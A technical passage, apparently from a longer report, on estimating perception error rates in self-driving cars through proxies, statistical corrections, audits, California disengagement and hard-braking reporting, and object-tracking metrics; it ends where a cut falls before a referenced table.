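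The most serious problem is that the offline model tends to miss the same objects as the car. Both use the same sensor data, and the developer has often trained both on the same labels. *OpenBox* (2025), which presents an automatic labelling method, acknowledges that in bad weather its labels inherit errors from the vision models it uses and often leave objects out. It also notes that distant objects return too few lidar points to place a box accurately. An on-board detector also performs poorly in those conditions. Using different sensors does not remove the overlap. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that a camera detector and a lidar detector missed the same 31 percent of objects in nuScenes. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed the same object 21 percent of the time.

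Suppose, for example, that the car misses 100 pedestrians and the offline model finds 60 of them. The proxy raised an alarm for 45 of those 60 but only 5 of the other 40, because people who are barely visible in the sensor data also give the proxy little to react to. Judged against the offline model, the proxy appears to catch 75 percent of misses, but it actually catches 50 percent. The developer also believes there were 60 misses instead of 100.

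### Using the car's own later observations

An object that the car first reports at 20 metres was usually already there when the car was 60 metres away. If it was a parked car or a fallen tree, the developer can be sure it was there and count the detection as late. The method needs no labels, so the developer can apply it to every encounter in the fleet.

Moving objects are harder to check. At 45 mph a car covers those 40 metres in two seconds, while a pedestrian can walk nearly three metres, enough to step out from behind a van. The developer has to project her track back in time and then check whether the sensors had a clear view of where she would have been. Lidar helps because a beam that ended at something nearer shows that the view was blocked. The projection becomes less certain the further back it goes. Ahuja and colleagues can test a filled gap because they have a sighting on each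 side of it, but for an object first reported at 20 metres, the developer has only the later sightings.

Like the pedestrian indicator in the previous section, hindsight reveals late detections but not objects that the car never reports.

### From an alarm rate to an error rate

Once the developer has some kind of reference, they divide the driving into units, such as ten-second clips. For each clip, they note whether it contains a real perception error and whether the proxy raised an alarm.

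The proxy's *sensitivity* is the share of clips with an error that trigger an alarm. Its *specificity* is the share of clips without an error that trigger no alarm. Its *predictive value* is the share of alarms that point to a real error. Engineers reading alarms care most about the predictive value, which depends on how common errors are. If almost every clip is free of errors, even a proxy with excellent specificity can produce mostly false alarms.

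Alarms come from clips with an error that the proxy caught and from clips without an error where it went off anyway. Therefore:

alarm rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) applies it to antibody surveys.

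Suppose a proxy raises an alarm in 0.12 percent of clips and has a sensitivity of 60 percent. If its specificity is 99.9 percent, the true rate is 0.0002 / 0.599, or about 0.03 percent. If its specificity is 99.95 percent, the true rate is 0.0007 / 0.5995, or about 0.12 percent. A difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity changes the calculated true rate by a factor of 3.5.

| In one million clips | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.95% |
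|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 499 |
| Correct alarms | 200 | 701 |
| Errors without an alarm | 134 | 467 |
| True error rate | 0.033% | 0.117% |
| Predictive value | 17% | 58% |

In the second case, the true error rate is close to the alarm rate only because there are about as many false alarms as missed errors.

Measuring specificity directly to this accuracy is laborious. In 10,000 clips without an error, the developer would expect ten false alarms in the first case and five in the second, and chance could easily hide the difference. It is much easier to label a few hundred of the alarms. Out of 200, about 33 would be real errors in the first case and 117 in the second. The developer can then multiply the alarm rate by this share, the predictive value, and divide by the sensitivity to get the same true rate without knowing the specificity.

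Sensitivity is the harder number to obtain, and mistakes in it directly affect the estimated error rate. If the proxy catches 30 percent of errors instead of the assumed 60, the true rate is twice the estimate. In the earlier example with the offline model, the developer would divide 45 confirmed misses by a sensitivity of 75 percent and get 60, which is only the number of misses the offline model could detect, because the correction cannot recover errors that are missing from the reference.

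The formula can also give a negative corrected rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens when the alarm rate is lower than the false alarm rate implied by the specificity. With an alarm rate of 0.12 percent, the result is negative at any specificity below 99.88 percent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, sets negative results to zero. Doing this for a safety claim would be dangerous, because a negative result more likely means that the assumed specificity is wrong or that the alarm count is too small.

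The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant. A proxy checked on dry summer days may have quite different values in November rain, so the developer needs separate values for the main conditions in the ODD.

The formula cannot estimate the number of faults if the proxy never raises an alarm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in an automatic judge of customer-service software that caught roughly a fifth of the known types of fault. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction could recover the number of faults there. The paper also warns against mixing units. In a car, the equivalent mistake would be to measure sensitivity per pedestrian and then apply it to an alarm rate per clip.

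### Why auditing the alarms cannot reveal misses

Auditing only the clips that the proxy flagged, where errors are concentrated, gives the proxy's predictive value but not its sensitivity, because the errors it missed are all in clips that nobody reviewed.

In *DriveDNA* (2026), a large audit of this type, five people watched video of driving manoeuvres that a set of rules had picked out of recorded trips. For five kinds of manoeuvre, 94.8 to 99.6 percent of the events were genuine, but for lane changes only 61.2 percent were. These figures don't show how many lane changes the rules missed. In the CROWD audit, the reviewer found 423 missing objects by searching each frame outside the detector's boxes. A reviewer who checked only the boxes would have found no errors.

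The remedy is to label a random sample of the clips that the proxy did not flag. A purely random audit is inefficient, though. In the case with 99.9 percent specificity, 15,000 random clips would contain about five errors. A stratified audit finds more errors with the same amount of labeling. The developer sorts the clips into groups, labels a larger share of the groups where errors are likely, and then scales each group's error count up to the size of the full group. The figures below are invented but fit the same case.

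| Group | Clips | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the proxy | 1,200 | 600 | 100 | 200 |
| Not flagged, night or rain | 48,800 | 4,880 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged, other | 950,000 | 9,500 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy caught an estimated 200 of 300 errors, so its sensitivity is about 67 percent. The developer labelled almost the same number of clips as in the random audit and found 110 errors to study.

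The last row is the weak point because each error found there would stand for 100. A single one would have lowered the estimated sensitivity to 50 percent. Even with none found in 9,500 clips, the group could still contain about 300 errors, which would put the sensitivity near 33 percent. Skipping the group because it looks safe would be a mistake, since unanticipated kinds of error are most likely to be there. *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset of rare objects on roads, addressed this concern by having people spend eight months inspecting every image, including those an automatic selector would have passed over.

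Alam and colleagues drew 40 frames from each of 12 combinations of continent and time of day, so night-time Oceania contributed as many frames as daytime Europe. Their 75 percent is an average over this sample, not scaled to each combination's share of the footage, so the figure for the footage as a whole could be somewhat different.

How reviewers work matters as much as which clips they see. Alam and colleagues warn that reviewers who are shown the detector's boxes may accept them too readily. Penquitt and colleagues measured a related bias by asking people to classify objects with and without a suggested class. In some datasets, people were more likely to choose the suggested class, though the effect was weak or absent in KITTI. A careful developer would mix flagged and unflagged clips, hide which is which, and have at least some reviewers start from the bare recording. In its audit of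 simulated driving, *FogDrive* (2026) took another sensible precaution by fixing the rules for what counts as a match before looking at any results.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Human labels are accurate but scarce. An offline model can label the whole fleet's driving, but it makes errors. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines the two. The developer computes the error rate from the machine labels, then corrects it by adding the average difference between human and machine labels on a random sample that has both.

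Suppose the offline model labels 100,000 pedestrian encounters and classes 0.8 percent as late detections. People label another 1,000 encounters and find 14 late detections, while the offline model classes 9 of the same 1,000 as late. Adding the difference of 0.5 percentage points to the 0.8 percent gives an estimate of 1.3 percent.

The human labels alone would have given 1.4 percent, so the benefit of adding the model's labels is greater precision. If 8 of the late detections are on both lists, the human and the model disagree on 7 encounters, and the standard error of the combined estimate is about 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the human labels alone. The developer would need nearly twice as many human labels to get the same precision without the model.

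In general the estimate is:

λ × (average machine label) + average of (human label − λ × machine label)

The first average covers the encounters that only the machine labelled, and the second covers the human sample. The weight λ was 1 in the example, and a developer with a poor offline model can choose a smaller one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states that for any fixed λ, the formula's estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are biased. Without the correction, the range calculated from machine labels did not contain the true value in any of the applications tested in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

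This partly corrects for shared errors. If the offline model misses the same pedestrians as the car but people can see them in the recording, the correction uses the human-labelled sample to estimate how many are missing and adds them to the count. It doesn't help if the sensors never captured the pedestrians or if the annotators simply approve the model's boxes. The human-labelled sample must also be random. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) relaxes this requirement by letting a model prioritise the most informative items for human labelling, while still producing valid estimates.

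*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the method as a continuous monitor. The experiment gradually added noise to the images a classifier was sorting and supplied one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm. The improvement is modest, and the images were small photographs rather than traffic scenes, but the true labels mattered more than the number of machine labels.

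The gain depends on how closely the two kinds of label agree. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the version of the method that chooses λ from the data does worse than human labels alone when the correlation between human and machine labels is too low. To avoid this with normally distributed data and n human labels, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.1 for 102 labels. Late detections are yes-or-no events, so that exact threshold doesn't apply to them, but low correlation is still a problem. An offline model that misses most of what the car misses will label those encounters as fine, and a hundred thousand such labels will add little to the human sample.

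## Disengagements and driver takeovers

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during testing, started by the test driver or the system. For about ten years it was the best-known measure of how well automated vehicles worked, because California required companies to count their disengagements and then published the counts. Its one real advantage as a proxy for perception error is that the test driver watches the road directly and may notice a pedestrian who never appears in the software's list of objects.

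### What companies filed in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for testing automated vehicles on the state's public roads. From the mid-2010s, every permit holder had to file an annual report with its monthly mileage in autonomous mode and the date, road type and cause of each disengagement. Seven companies filed for the first period, September 2014 to November 2015: Bosch, Delphi, Google, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla and Volkswagen. Tesla reported no disengagements and gave no other data. By January 2017, BMW, Ford, GM and Honda had joined and the state's database held 5,326 entries, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, a 2017 paper by Favarò and colleagues.

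Since the reports contained both mileage and disengagements, news outlets could calculate miles per disengagement, which they used to rank the companies each year. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Google in the first period and 980 for Mercedes-Benz, or roughly 900 miles per disengagement compared with one. Towards the end of the period, Google's rate was down to about 0.18 per 1,000 miles. By 2019 one manufacturer had reached 0.076 per 1,000 miles, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes as promising.

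### What researchers found in the reports

Dixit and colleagues analyzed disengagements from 460,097 autonomous miles, 92 percent of them Google's, and sorted them by the causes the companies had given. The largest category was system failure, which covered both hardware and software, followed by driver-initiated takeovers. There was no category for perception. A failure of the detection technology would mostly have counted as system failure, but a wrongly detected traffic light came under road infrastructure and sun glare under weather. System failures made up 652 of the 678 disengagements in their analysis of reaction times by cause, so the label was little help in telling one kind of problem from another.

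Two studies from 2018 used a few more years of reports. Favarò and colleagues analysed how often disengagements occurred and how many miles passed between them. They regarded disengagements as rare but important signals for improving vehicles and regulation. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues covered 1,116,605 miles and 5,328 disengagements in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*. They attributed 64 percent of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control combined.

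Boggs and colleagues (2020) had a far larger sample of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, a paper on automated shuttles, reports their finding that the maturity of the technology and specific triggers, such as hardware and software issues, affected how likely a disengagement was. According to the same summary, analysts should separate disengagements started by the system from those started by the driver. The sample is 30 times the size of the state's database in January 2017. Companies had increased their driving since then, but much of the difference is probably due to some of them logging almost every deactivation.

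California did not require uniform terms for causes, so all these researchers had to interpret the companies' own wording. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) built its categories from the companies' descriptions. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, assessed the reports for 2014 to 2019 by hand to turn them into usable data. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) trained a language-processing model to sort the reports from 2014 to 2020.

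| Study | Disengagements studied | Category that includes perception | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | First reports, 2014–15 | System failure, with some cases under infrastructure and weather | Largest category |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 5,328 | Machine learning for perception, decision and control | 64% |
| *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* | Reports from 2014 to 2020 | Perception, localisation and mapping, planning and control | Over 75% |
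| *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* | 41 that preceded a crash | Vehicle system problems | None |

The two percentages are upper limits for perception, since both include planning errors. The zero in the last row may mean that drivers caught the system's own errors early enough, and that crashes followed only when somebody else on the road drove recklessly. It may also reflect how the companies wrote the descriptions, since a short summary that blames another driver may leave out that the software was slow to detect that driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the public data can't identify the underlying cause of a failure, although somebody with access to the vehicle's logs could.

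### Why a lower rate need not mean better perception

For a company's disengagement rate to track its perception errors, everything else that affects the rate has to stay the same. A simple model shows how much else there is:

disengagements per mile = e × (m × t + o) × r

Here e is the number of encounters per mile with other road users, m is the share of encounters with a perception error, and t is the share of those errors that lead to a takeover. The variable o is the number of takeovers per encounter for all other reasons, and r is the share of takeovers that the company reports.

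Suppose a car has one encounter per mile and makes a perception error in 2 of every 1,000 encounters. Drivers take over after a quarter of these errors, and also once per 2,000 encounters for other reasons. If the company reports every takeover, its rate is one disengagement per 1,000 miles. Halving the perception error rate lowers this to 0.75. The rate also falls to 0.75 if perception is unchanged but drivers respond to half as many errors. Halving either the encounters per mile or the share of takeovers reported lowers it to 0.5, which looks like more progress than halving the error rate, even though perception has not improved.

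*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that drivers may come to trust a vehicle more even if the system hasn't changed. Dixit and colleagues measured how long drivers took to assume control after an alert and found an average of about 0.83 seconds at both Google and Mercedes-Benz. A car at 45 mph covers 17 metres in that time. Drivers took longer to respond as the cars accumulated miles, which Dixit and colleagues interpret as growing trust. That trust may have been deserved if the software was improving, but a more relaxed driver will probably also take over less often when it isn't.

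They also found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They attributed this mainly to trust as well, arguing that drivers who often see the system disengage are quicker to step in. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported both types, and their overall rates differed by a factor of almost 900, so pooling their months would give a strong correlation regardless of how much drivers trusted the system. Difficult roads would also increase both types at once. If the explanation is right, though, the measure is less reliable, because both counts could fall without any change in the detector. Engineers can raise the threshold at which the system hands over control, and drivers who then see fewer alarms may intervene less too.

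Company policy affects the number more directly. According to Dixit and colleagues, companies mainly wanted to gather as much data as possible while operating safely, rather than to minimise disengagements. They told test drivers to take over whenever they felt it necessary, including for ride comfort. A company with stricter instructions would therefore have ranked lower, even though its testing was safer.

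The reporting requirement was also open to interpretation. Google counted a driver's takeover only when safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. The DMV later described the requirement as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. If a driver switched to manual to pull into a car park, a company following the DMV's description would report it and Google would not. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* matched the crash reports with the annual disengagement reports and found that some disengagements mentioned in the crash reports were missing from the annual reports.

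The choice of roads can change the takeover rate even if the drivers, the policy and the counting rules stay the same. In an invented example, a company drives 100,000 miles in each of two years. Its drivers take over 5 times per 1,000 miles in the city centre and once per 1,000 miles in the suburbs. In both years and on both kinds of road, the detector reports one in every 1,000 crossing pedestrians late.

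| | City miles | Suburban miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 75,000 | 25,000 | 375 + 25 = 400 | 250 |
| Second year | 25,000 | 75,000 | 125 + 75 = 200 | 500 |

The company has doubled its miles per disengagement by shifting driving from the city to the suburbs. It may have had good reasons, such as a new depot or customer there. Anyone who has the mileage for each type of road can easily correct for the shift. Separate rates for the city and the suburbs would be 5 and 1 disengagements per 1,000 miles in both years, and weighting them by the first year's mix of mileage would give 4 in both years. California's reports listed the type of road for each disengagement but gave mileage only as monthly totals, so outsiders couldn't make this correction.

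Takeover records also omit errors that nobody in the car notices. A test driver sees the road and the car's behaviour, so has no reason to intervene when an error doesn't affect that behaviour, such as when the detector misses a pedestrian who stays on the kerb. The same detector may later miss a pedestrian who steps into the road. Drivers can also fail to notice dangerous errors, as the operator in the Tempe crash did.

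Antonante and colleagues write that less frequent disengagements indicate better vehicle behaviour but are not evidence that the system is safe. Even the first claim is justified only if the company can show that the roads, drivers and counting rules stayed much the same.

### What a takeover can still reveal

Takeovers are still worth examining. Recording them takes almost no extra effort, because the test driver is in the car anyway and the log already includes the time of each takeover. Each one gives engineers a reason to review a specific minute of a recording they would otherwise never open.

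The driver's judgement is also valuable because it comes from outside the perception system. In the 2014 to 2020 reports, drivers started more than 80 percent of the disengagements, and more than 75 percent of the disengagements resulted from errors in the automated system. These two groups must overlap, so in at least 55 percent of all disengagements, a driver stepped in because of a system error. Many of these would have been planning errors, and the companies assigned the causes, but the software still did not act first on a large number of errors.

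*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier studies in which automatic disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The review takes this as a sign that people still did not trust the technology. It could equally mean that engineers had fixed the failures the system could recognise, leaving the ones that only a person could see.

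Counterfactual simulation can identify the takeovers that prevented a collision. Engineers load the recorded scene into a simulator, remove the driver's intervention, and check whether the driving software would have hit anything. Google did this for the 69 manual disengagements in its first report and found that 13 would have ended in a collision without the takeover, or about one per 33,000 autonomous miles. Google also considered the other 56 safety-critical because they involved, for example, the need to perceive traffic lights properly or to yield to pedestrians and cyclists.

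The simulation's result depends on how the simulated pedestrians and drivers react, which is a guess once the car's path departs from the recording. Perception errors can also make the result wrong. If the simulator builds the scene from the car's own object list, a pedestrian the car failed to detect will be missing from the simulation too, and the simulated car will drive through the spot where she stood without a recorded collision. Engineers have to find her in the raw sensor data and add her to the scene.

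Within a company, takeovers can support a sound safety performance indicator. The metric could be the number of takeovers in which a review of the recording confirms a missed or late pedestrian detection, per 1,000 pedestrian encounters, calculated separately for each road type and software version. The review excludes takeovers made for comfort, and dividing by encounters adjusts for changes in the roads driven. The count would still omit errors that the driver overlooked, so the developer would also need to label a random sample of driving without takeovers.

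### What California collects instead

On 28 April 2026, California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it had adopted rules that focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The rules no longer require disengagement reports. The April 2025 draft still included this requirement, but companies objected and asked to report system failures instead, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

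The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It accepted companies' argument that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially with a test driver aboard, and are the least directly connected with safety of the available measures. The companies had an obvious interest in ending a ranking that embarrassed many of them, but their argument about routine takeovers was sound. The ranking combined those takeovers with errors that drivers had caught, and nobody outside the companies could separate the two.

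For cars with a test driver, the main replacement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving on a sustained basis, including when the system's performance is degraded or inhibited. The company must report each time the test driver took over in response to such a failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. The kind of filtering Google did in 2015 therefore no longer affects what the state receives.

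An immobilisation occurs when a vehicle operating without a driver stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A reportable braking event occurs when the automated system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

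A company's permit determines which of these it reports. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also distinguishes between levels of automation. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over, but Levels 4 and 5 don't require one.

| Permit | System failures | Immobilisations | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Monthly | Not required | Monthly |
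| Testing without a driver | Not required | Monthly | Monthly |
| Deployment, Level 3 | Quarterly | Not required | Previous 12 months, with the original application |
| Deployment, Level 4 or 5 | Not required | Quarterly | Previous 12 months, with the original application |

All permit holders also report mileage and collisions. The collision reports reuse the federal form, and the law firm Covington notes that the new duties overlap with federal ones. The new monthly reports for testing start 120 days after the rules take effect, so they cannot show a trend yet.

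The definition of a system failure could exclude many of the perception errors that matter most. If a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian even though nothing is broken, and the test driver brakes for her, the company has to decide whether the error is a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". A cautious company might report it, because the wording on degraded performance allows that. Another could treat it as a single error by a system that was otherwise working and report nothing. Under the old rule, the takeover would have been counted, though it would have been hard to distinguish from the many routine ones.

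The form still has no category for perception as a cause. Its categories are software issue, hardware issue, other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies, and collisions. The company must add a plain-language description with enough detail for a non-technical reader, and the DMV can request camera footage and tracking data from the 30 seconds before the event. The description and the requested data may be more informative about perception than the count.

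### Stops, calls for help and hard braking

When no driver is aboard to take over, developers have to rely on other events, all of which depend on the car's software having detected something.

A request for remote assistance is the closest equivalent of an automatic disengagement. California defines a remote assistant as someone who gives the vehicle information or advice when it encounters a situation it cannot manage, while a remote driver steers and brakes in real time. If a car stops behind an object it can't identify and the assistant, looking through the cameras, replies that it is an empty bag, the company learns of a probable perception error and gets a human label for it. Across a large fleet, such replies could provide useful labelled examples of false detections and misclassifications.

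Requests for remote assistance reveal much less about missed objects, because a car that has not detected a cyclist will not send a request about one. A remote assistant can also tell a vehicle to make a safe stop, but would do so for a missed cyclist only if they were watching that car's cameras at the right moment. The number of requests also depends on the confidence threshold below which the car requests help. If engineers lower it from 90 to 80 percent, requests will fall immediately even though the detector is the same. California's regular reports don't include a count of requests. The safety case that companies submit has to describe what triggers a request and how quickly assistants respond, but companies don't release the counts.

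Immobilisations are rarer and more serious, since they include only the stops that advice could not resolve. A phantom obstacle in the lane or a blocked camera could cause one, but so could a flat tyre or a lost data connection. The form records where the car stopped, how long it stood there, what people did to move it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but not why it stopped. This is a reasonable way to measure disruption to traffic, but the DMV would have to request more information on individual cases to learn anything about perception.

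Hard braking has the most direct link with perception, so the company uses the form to report the type of object that triggered each event, its distance and the closing speed. The deceleration the car needed is v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d the distance. For a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and a closing speed of 15 m/s (34 mph), this is 5.6 m/s², an emergency stop. A cluster of such cases would suggest late detection, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van produces the same figures even if the detector reacts instantly.

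The reported object type is the one the software perceived, so a phantom that the software classified as a car appears as another vehicle rather than under the option "no recognized object". The DMV settled for the perceived type because companies objected that identifying the real object would take a lot of manual work. It also dropped a requirement to describe the factors that contributed to each event. Both changes reduce the work of reporting, but they also remove the check of the software's perception against what was really there.

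The thresholds exclude some important errors. The DMV set them to avoid collecting harmless manoeuvres, and chose faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. That choice makes sense for rear-end collisions, but it leaves out streets with limits of 25 or 30 mph, where many encounters between cars and pedestrians happen. The deceleration threshold also leaves out long, moderate braking for a phantom, as in the case that Kaul and colleagues examined. And since the mileage reports don't separate roads by speed limit, outsiders can't calculate a rate per mile on the roads where events are counted. A company that moves its test cars from 40 mph roads to 25 mph streets will report fewer events per mile driven, a flaw the disengagement figures shared.

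A low count can result from a more dangerous design. Uber's one-second braking delay, for example, would have reduced the number of hard-braking events. If the perception system misses an object completely, the vehicle does not brake for it, so the count does not rise.

While developers still have test drivers, they can measure how many perception errors these proxies miss. Suppose engineers confirm 200 takeovers in which the software missed a pedestrian or detected her late. They replay each one with the pedestrian restored and the driver's intervention removed, and in 30 of them the car brakes hard or asks for help. Together, the two proxies would catch 15 percent of the errors that drivers noticed. Once the drivers have left, the developer can no longer collect new cases, and the 15 percent applies only to the software version and the roads on which the takeovers occurred.

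## Broken tracks, identity switches and flicker

A pedestrian on an open road cannot vanish for half a second, turn into a bicycle or jump two metres sideways. If the car's object list shows any of these, the software has almost certainly made an error, even if nobody knows what was really there. Developers can search for such inconsistencies on every car in a fleet, without labels or a test driver.

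### How software follows an object

A detector often examines each frame (one camera image or one lidar scan) by itself. A tracker then links the detections from successive frames into tracks. In a common design, it goes through five steps for each new frame:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be by now, from the object's last position and speed.
2. It matches the new detections to these predictions, typically by how much the boxes overlap.
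3. It updates each matched track, placing the object somewhere between the predicted and the detected position. A Kalman filter, the usual tool for this, gives more weight to whichever of the two is less uncertain.
4. It starts a new track, with a new identity number, for each detection that matches nothing. Many trackers withhold a new track from the planner until several detections have confirmed it.
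5. It deletes any track that has gone without a match for a set number of frames. Until then, the track continues on predictions alone.

A fragmentation is a break in the record of one object. An identity switch is a change in an object's identity number, which can happen when the tracker deletes the track during a break and later starts another, or when two objects pass close to each other and swap numbers. Class flicker is a rapid change in an object's assigned type, such as from vehicle to bicycle and back, and box jitter is unsteadiness in the box's position or size. Usage varies a little, and *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking systems, equates fragmentations with missed links between detections of one object and groups identity switches with mergers, in which one track covers two objects.

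The software can't calculate speed or heading from a single position, so after a track restarts, the planner may briefly have no estimate of whether a pedestrian is walking or standing. After an identity switch, the software may give the pedestrian the speed of the van that just passed her. Jitter also distorts speed. At 10 frames a second, a 20-centimetre error between two frames looks like 2 m/s, which is faster than most people walk.

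### Scoring tracks against ground truth

Researchers compare trackers on labelled recordings, where they know which object each box belongs to. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, set out the main scores. The most common is multi-object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / labelled boxes

An identity switch counts here when an object's identity number differs from the one it had at its previous correct detection.

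IDF1 instead pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole recording:

IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

IDTP is the number of boxes on which the object and its paired track match. IDFN is the number of labelled boxes left over, and IDFP is the number of reported boxes left over.

Luiten and colleagues thought that MOTA gave too much weight to detection and IDF1 too much to linking. Their own score, HOTA, gives each correct detection c a value for how well its track follows its object:

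A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

TPA counts the correct detections with the same object and the same track as c, including c itself. FNA counts the object's other labelled boxes, which the detector missed or the tracker put in a different track. FPA counts the track's other boxes, which belong to a different object or to none. Then:

HOTA = √( sum of A(c) over all correct detections / (correct detections + misses + false detections) )

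The published score is the average over 19 settings for how closely a reported box must overlap the labelled one.

Suppose a car records 10 frames a second and another vehicle is in view for 40 frames. The detector misses the vehicle in four frames and reports it accurately in the other 36, so recall is 90 percent. The four misses can be scattered or consecutive. If they are consecutive, the tracker may keep the old track or start a new one. In the table, the consecutive misses fall in the middle of the sequence and the car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph).

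| | Scattered | Consecutive, track survives | Consecutive, new track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| MOTA | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| IDF1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| HOTA | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Longest gap | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Distance travelled in that gap | 1.5 m | 6 m | 6 m |

None of the three tracking scores distinguishes scattered misses from a single long gap as long as the track survives. Prediction covers part of the gap, but only if the other vehicle keeps moving as before. If it brakes at 6 m/s² throughout the 0.4 seconds, a constant-speed prediction will be off by about half a metre and 2.4 m/s.

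A stability score can rank scattered misses as worse than one long gap, although the long gap is probably more dangerous. The fragment error in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (Zhang and Wang, 2016) is the number of times an object's status changes between detected and missed, divided by the number of frames minus one and averaged over all objects. For one object tracked over 40 frames, four scattered misses make eight changes, an error of 8/39, or 0.21, while four consecutive misses make two changes, an error of 0.05. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a gap of just over 0.4 seconds was enough to make the controller brake late. A safety indicator should therefore record how long each gap lasts as well as how many there are.

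How much a lost identity matters depends on how the planner uses it. Luiten and colleagues suggest that a driver assistance system must above all detect every pedestrian without false detections, and that linking detections correctly may matter less. They add that predicting short-term motion requires an accurate recent path, but not an unbroken track. By that reasoning, a new identity number is harmless if the software carries over the object's positions from the last second or so.

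All these scores require ground truth. MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA include misses, and nobody can tell whether two tracks belong to the same person without knowing who was there. The fragment error is also measured over the real object's whole path.

### Measures that need no labels

Without labels, a developer can only check whether the tracks are internally consistent. Four measures cover most of the errors above, but each can also be triggered by something other than a tracking error, which the developer has to rule out.

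| Measure | How to calculate it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Missed frames inside tracks, divided by all frames in tracks | Another object blocks the view |
| Births and deaths in open view | Tracks that start or end close to the car, away from the edge of the sensor's view and not behind anything, per 1,000 tracks | Somebody gets out of a parked car |
| Class changes | Changes of class, divided by total track time in seconds | A cyclist dismounts |
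| Impossible jumps | Movements that would need more speed or acceleration than the object can have | The car has misjudged its own movement |

The first two measures have to be used together, because a developer who counted only gaps could improve the figure by deleting tracks sooner. In the worked example, the gap measure is 4/40, or 10 percent, if the track survives. If the tracker deletes the track, the gap falls between two tracks and the measure drops to zero, but the developer can still see one death and one birth in open view.

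If the limit for impossible jumps is set at the highest acceleration a car can physically reach, small position errors will make almost every track break it. A car with good tyres on dry asphalt can brake at roughly 10 m/s². At 10 frames a second, a single position that is off by 10 centimetres implies an acceleration of 20 m/s² if the software calculates it from three successive positions. The developer can calculate acceleration over a longer interval, such as half a second, or set the limit on the size of the jump itself.

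Chen, Wu and colleagues built a full set of label-free measures for robots in *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019). They measured the share of missed frames inside tracks, the share of tracks with any gap, and the time taken up by tracks shorter than 3 and 10 frames. The sum of these, after rescaling, is their continuity error. To measure jitter, they used a Fourier transform to separate movement into slow and fast components, and gave the fast ones more weight.

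Chen and colleagues tested seven detectors on ImageNet VID, a general collection of labelled video clips, so they could compare the label-free measures with ordinary accuracy. The table shows four of them. The last column gives the continuity error after they added software that filled gaps and suppressed short tracks.

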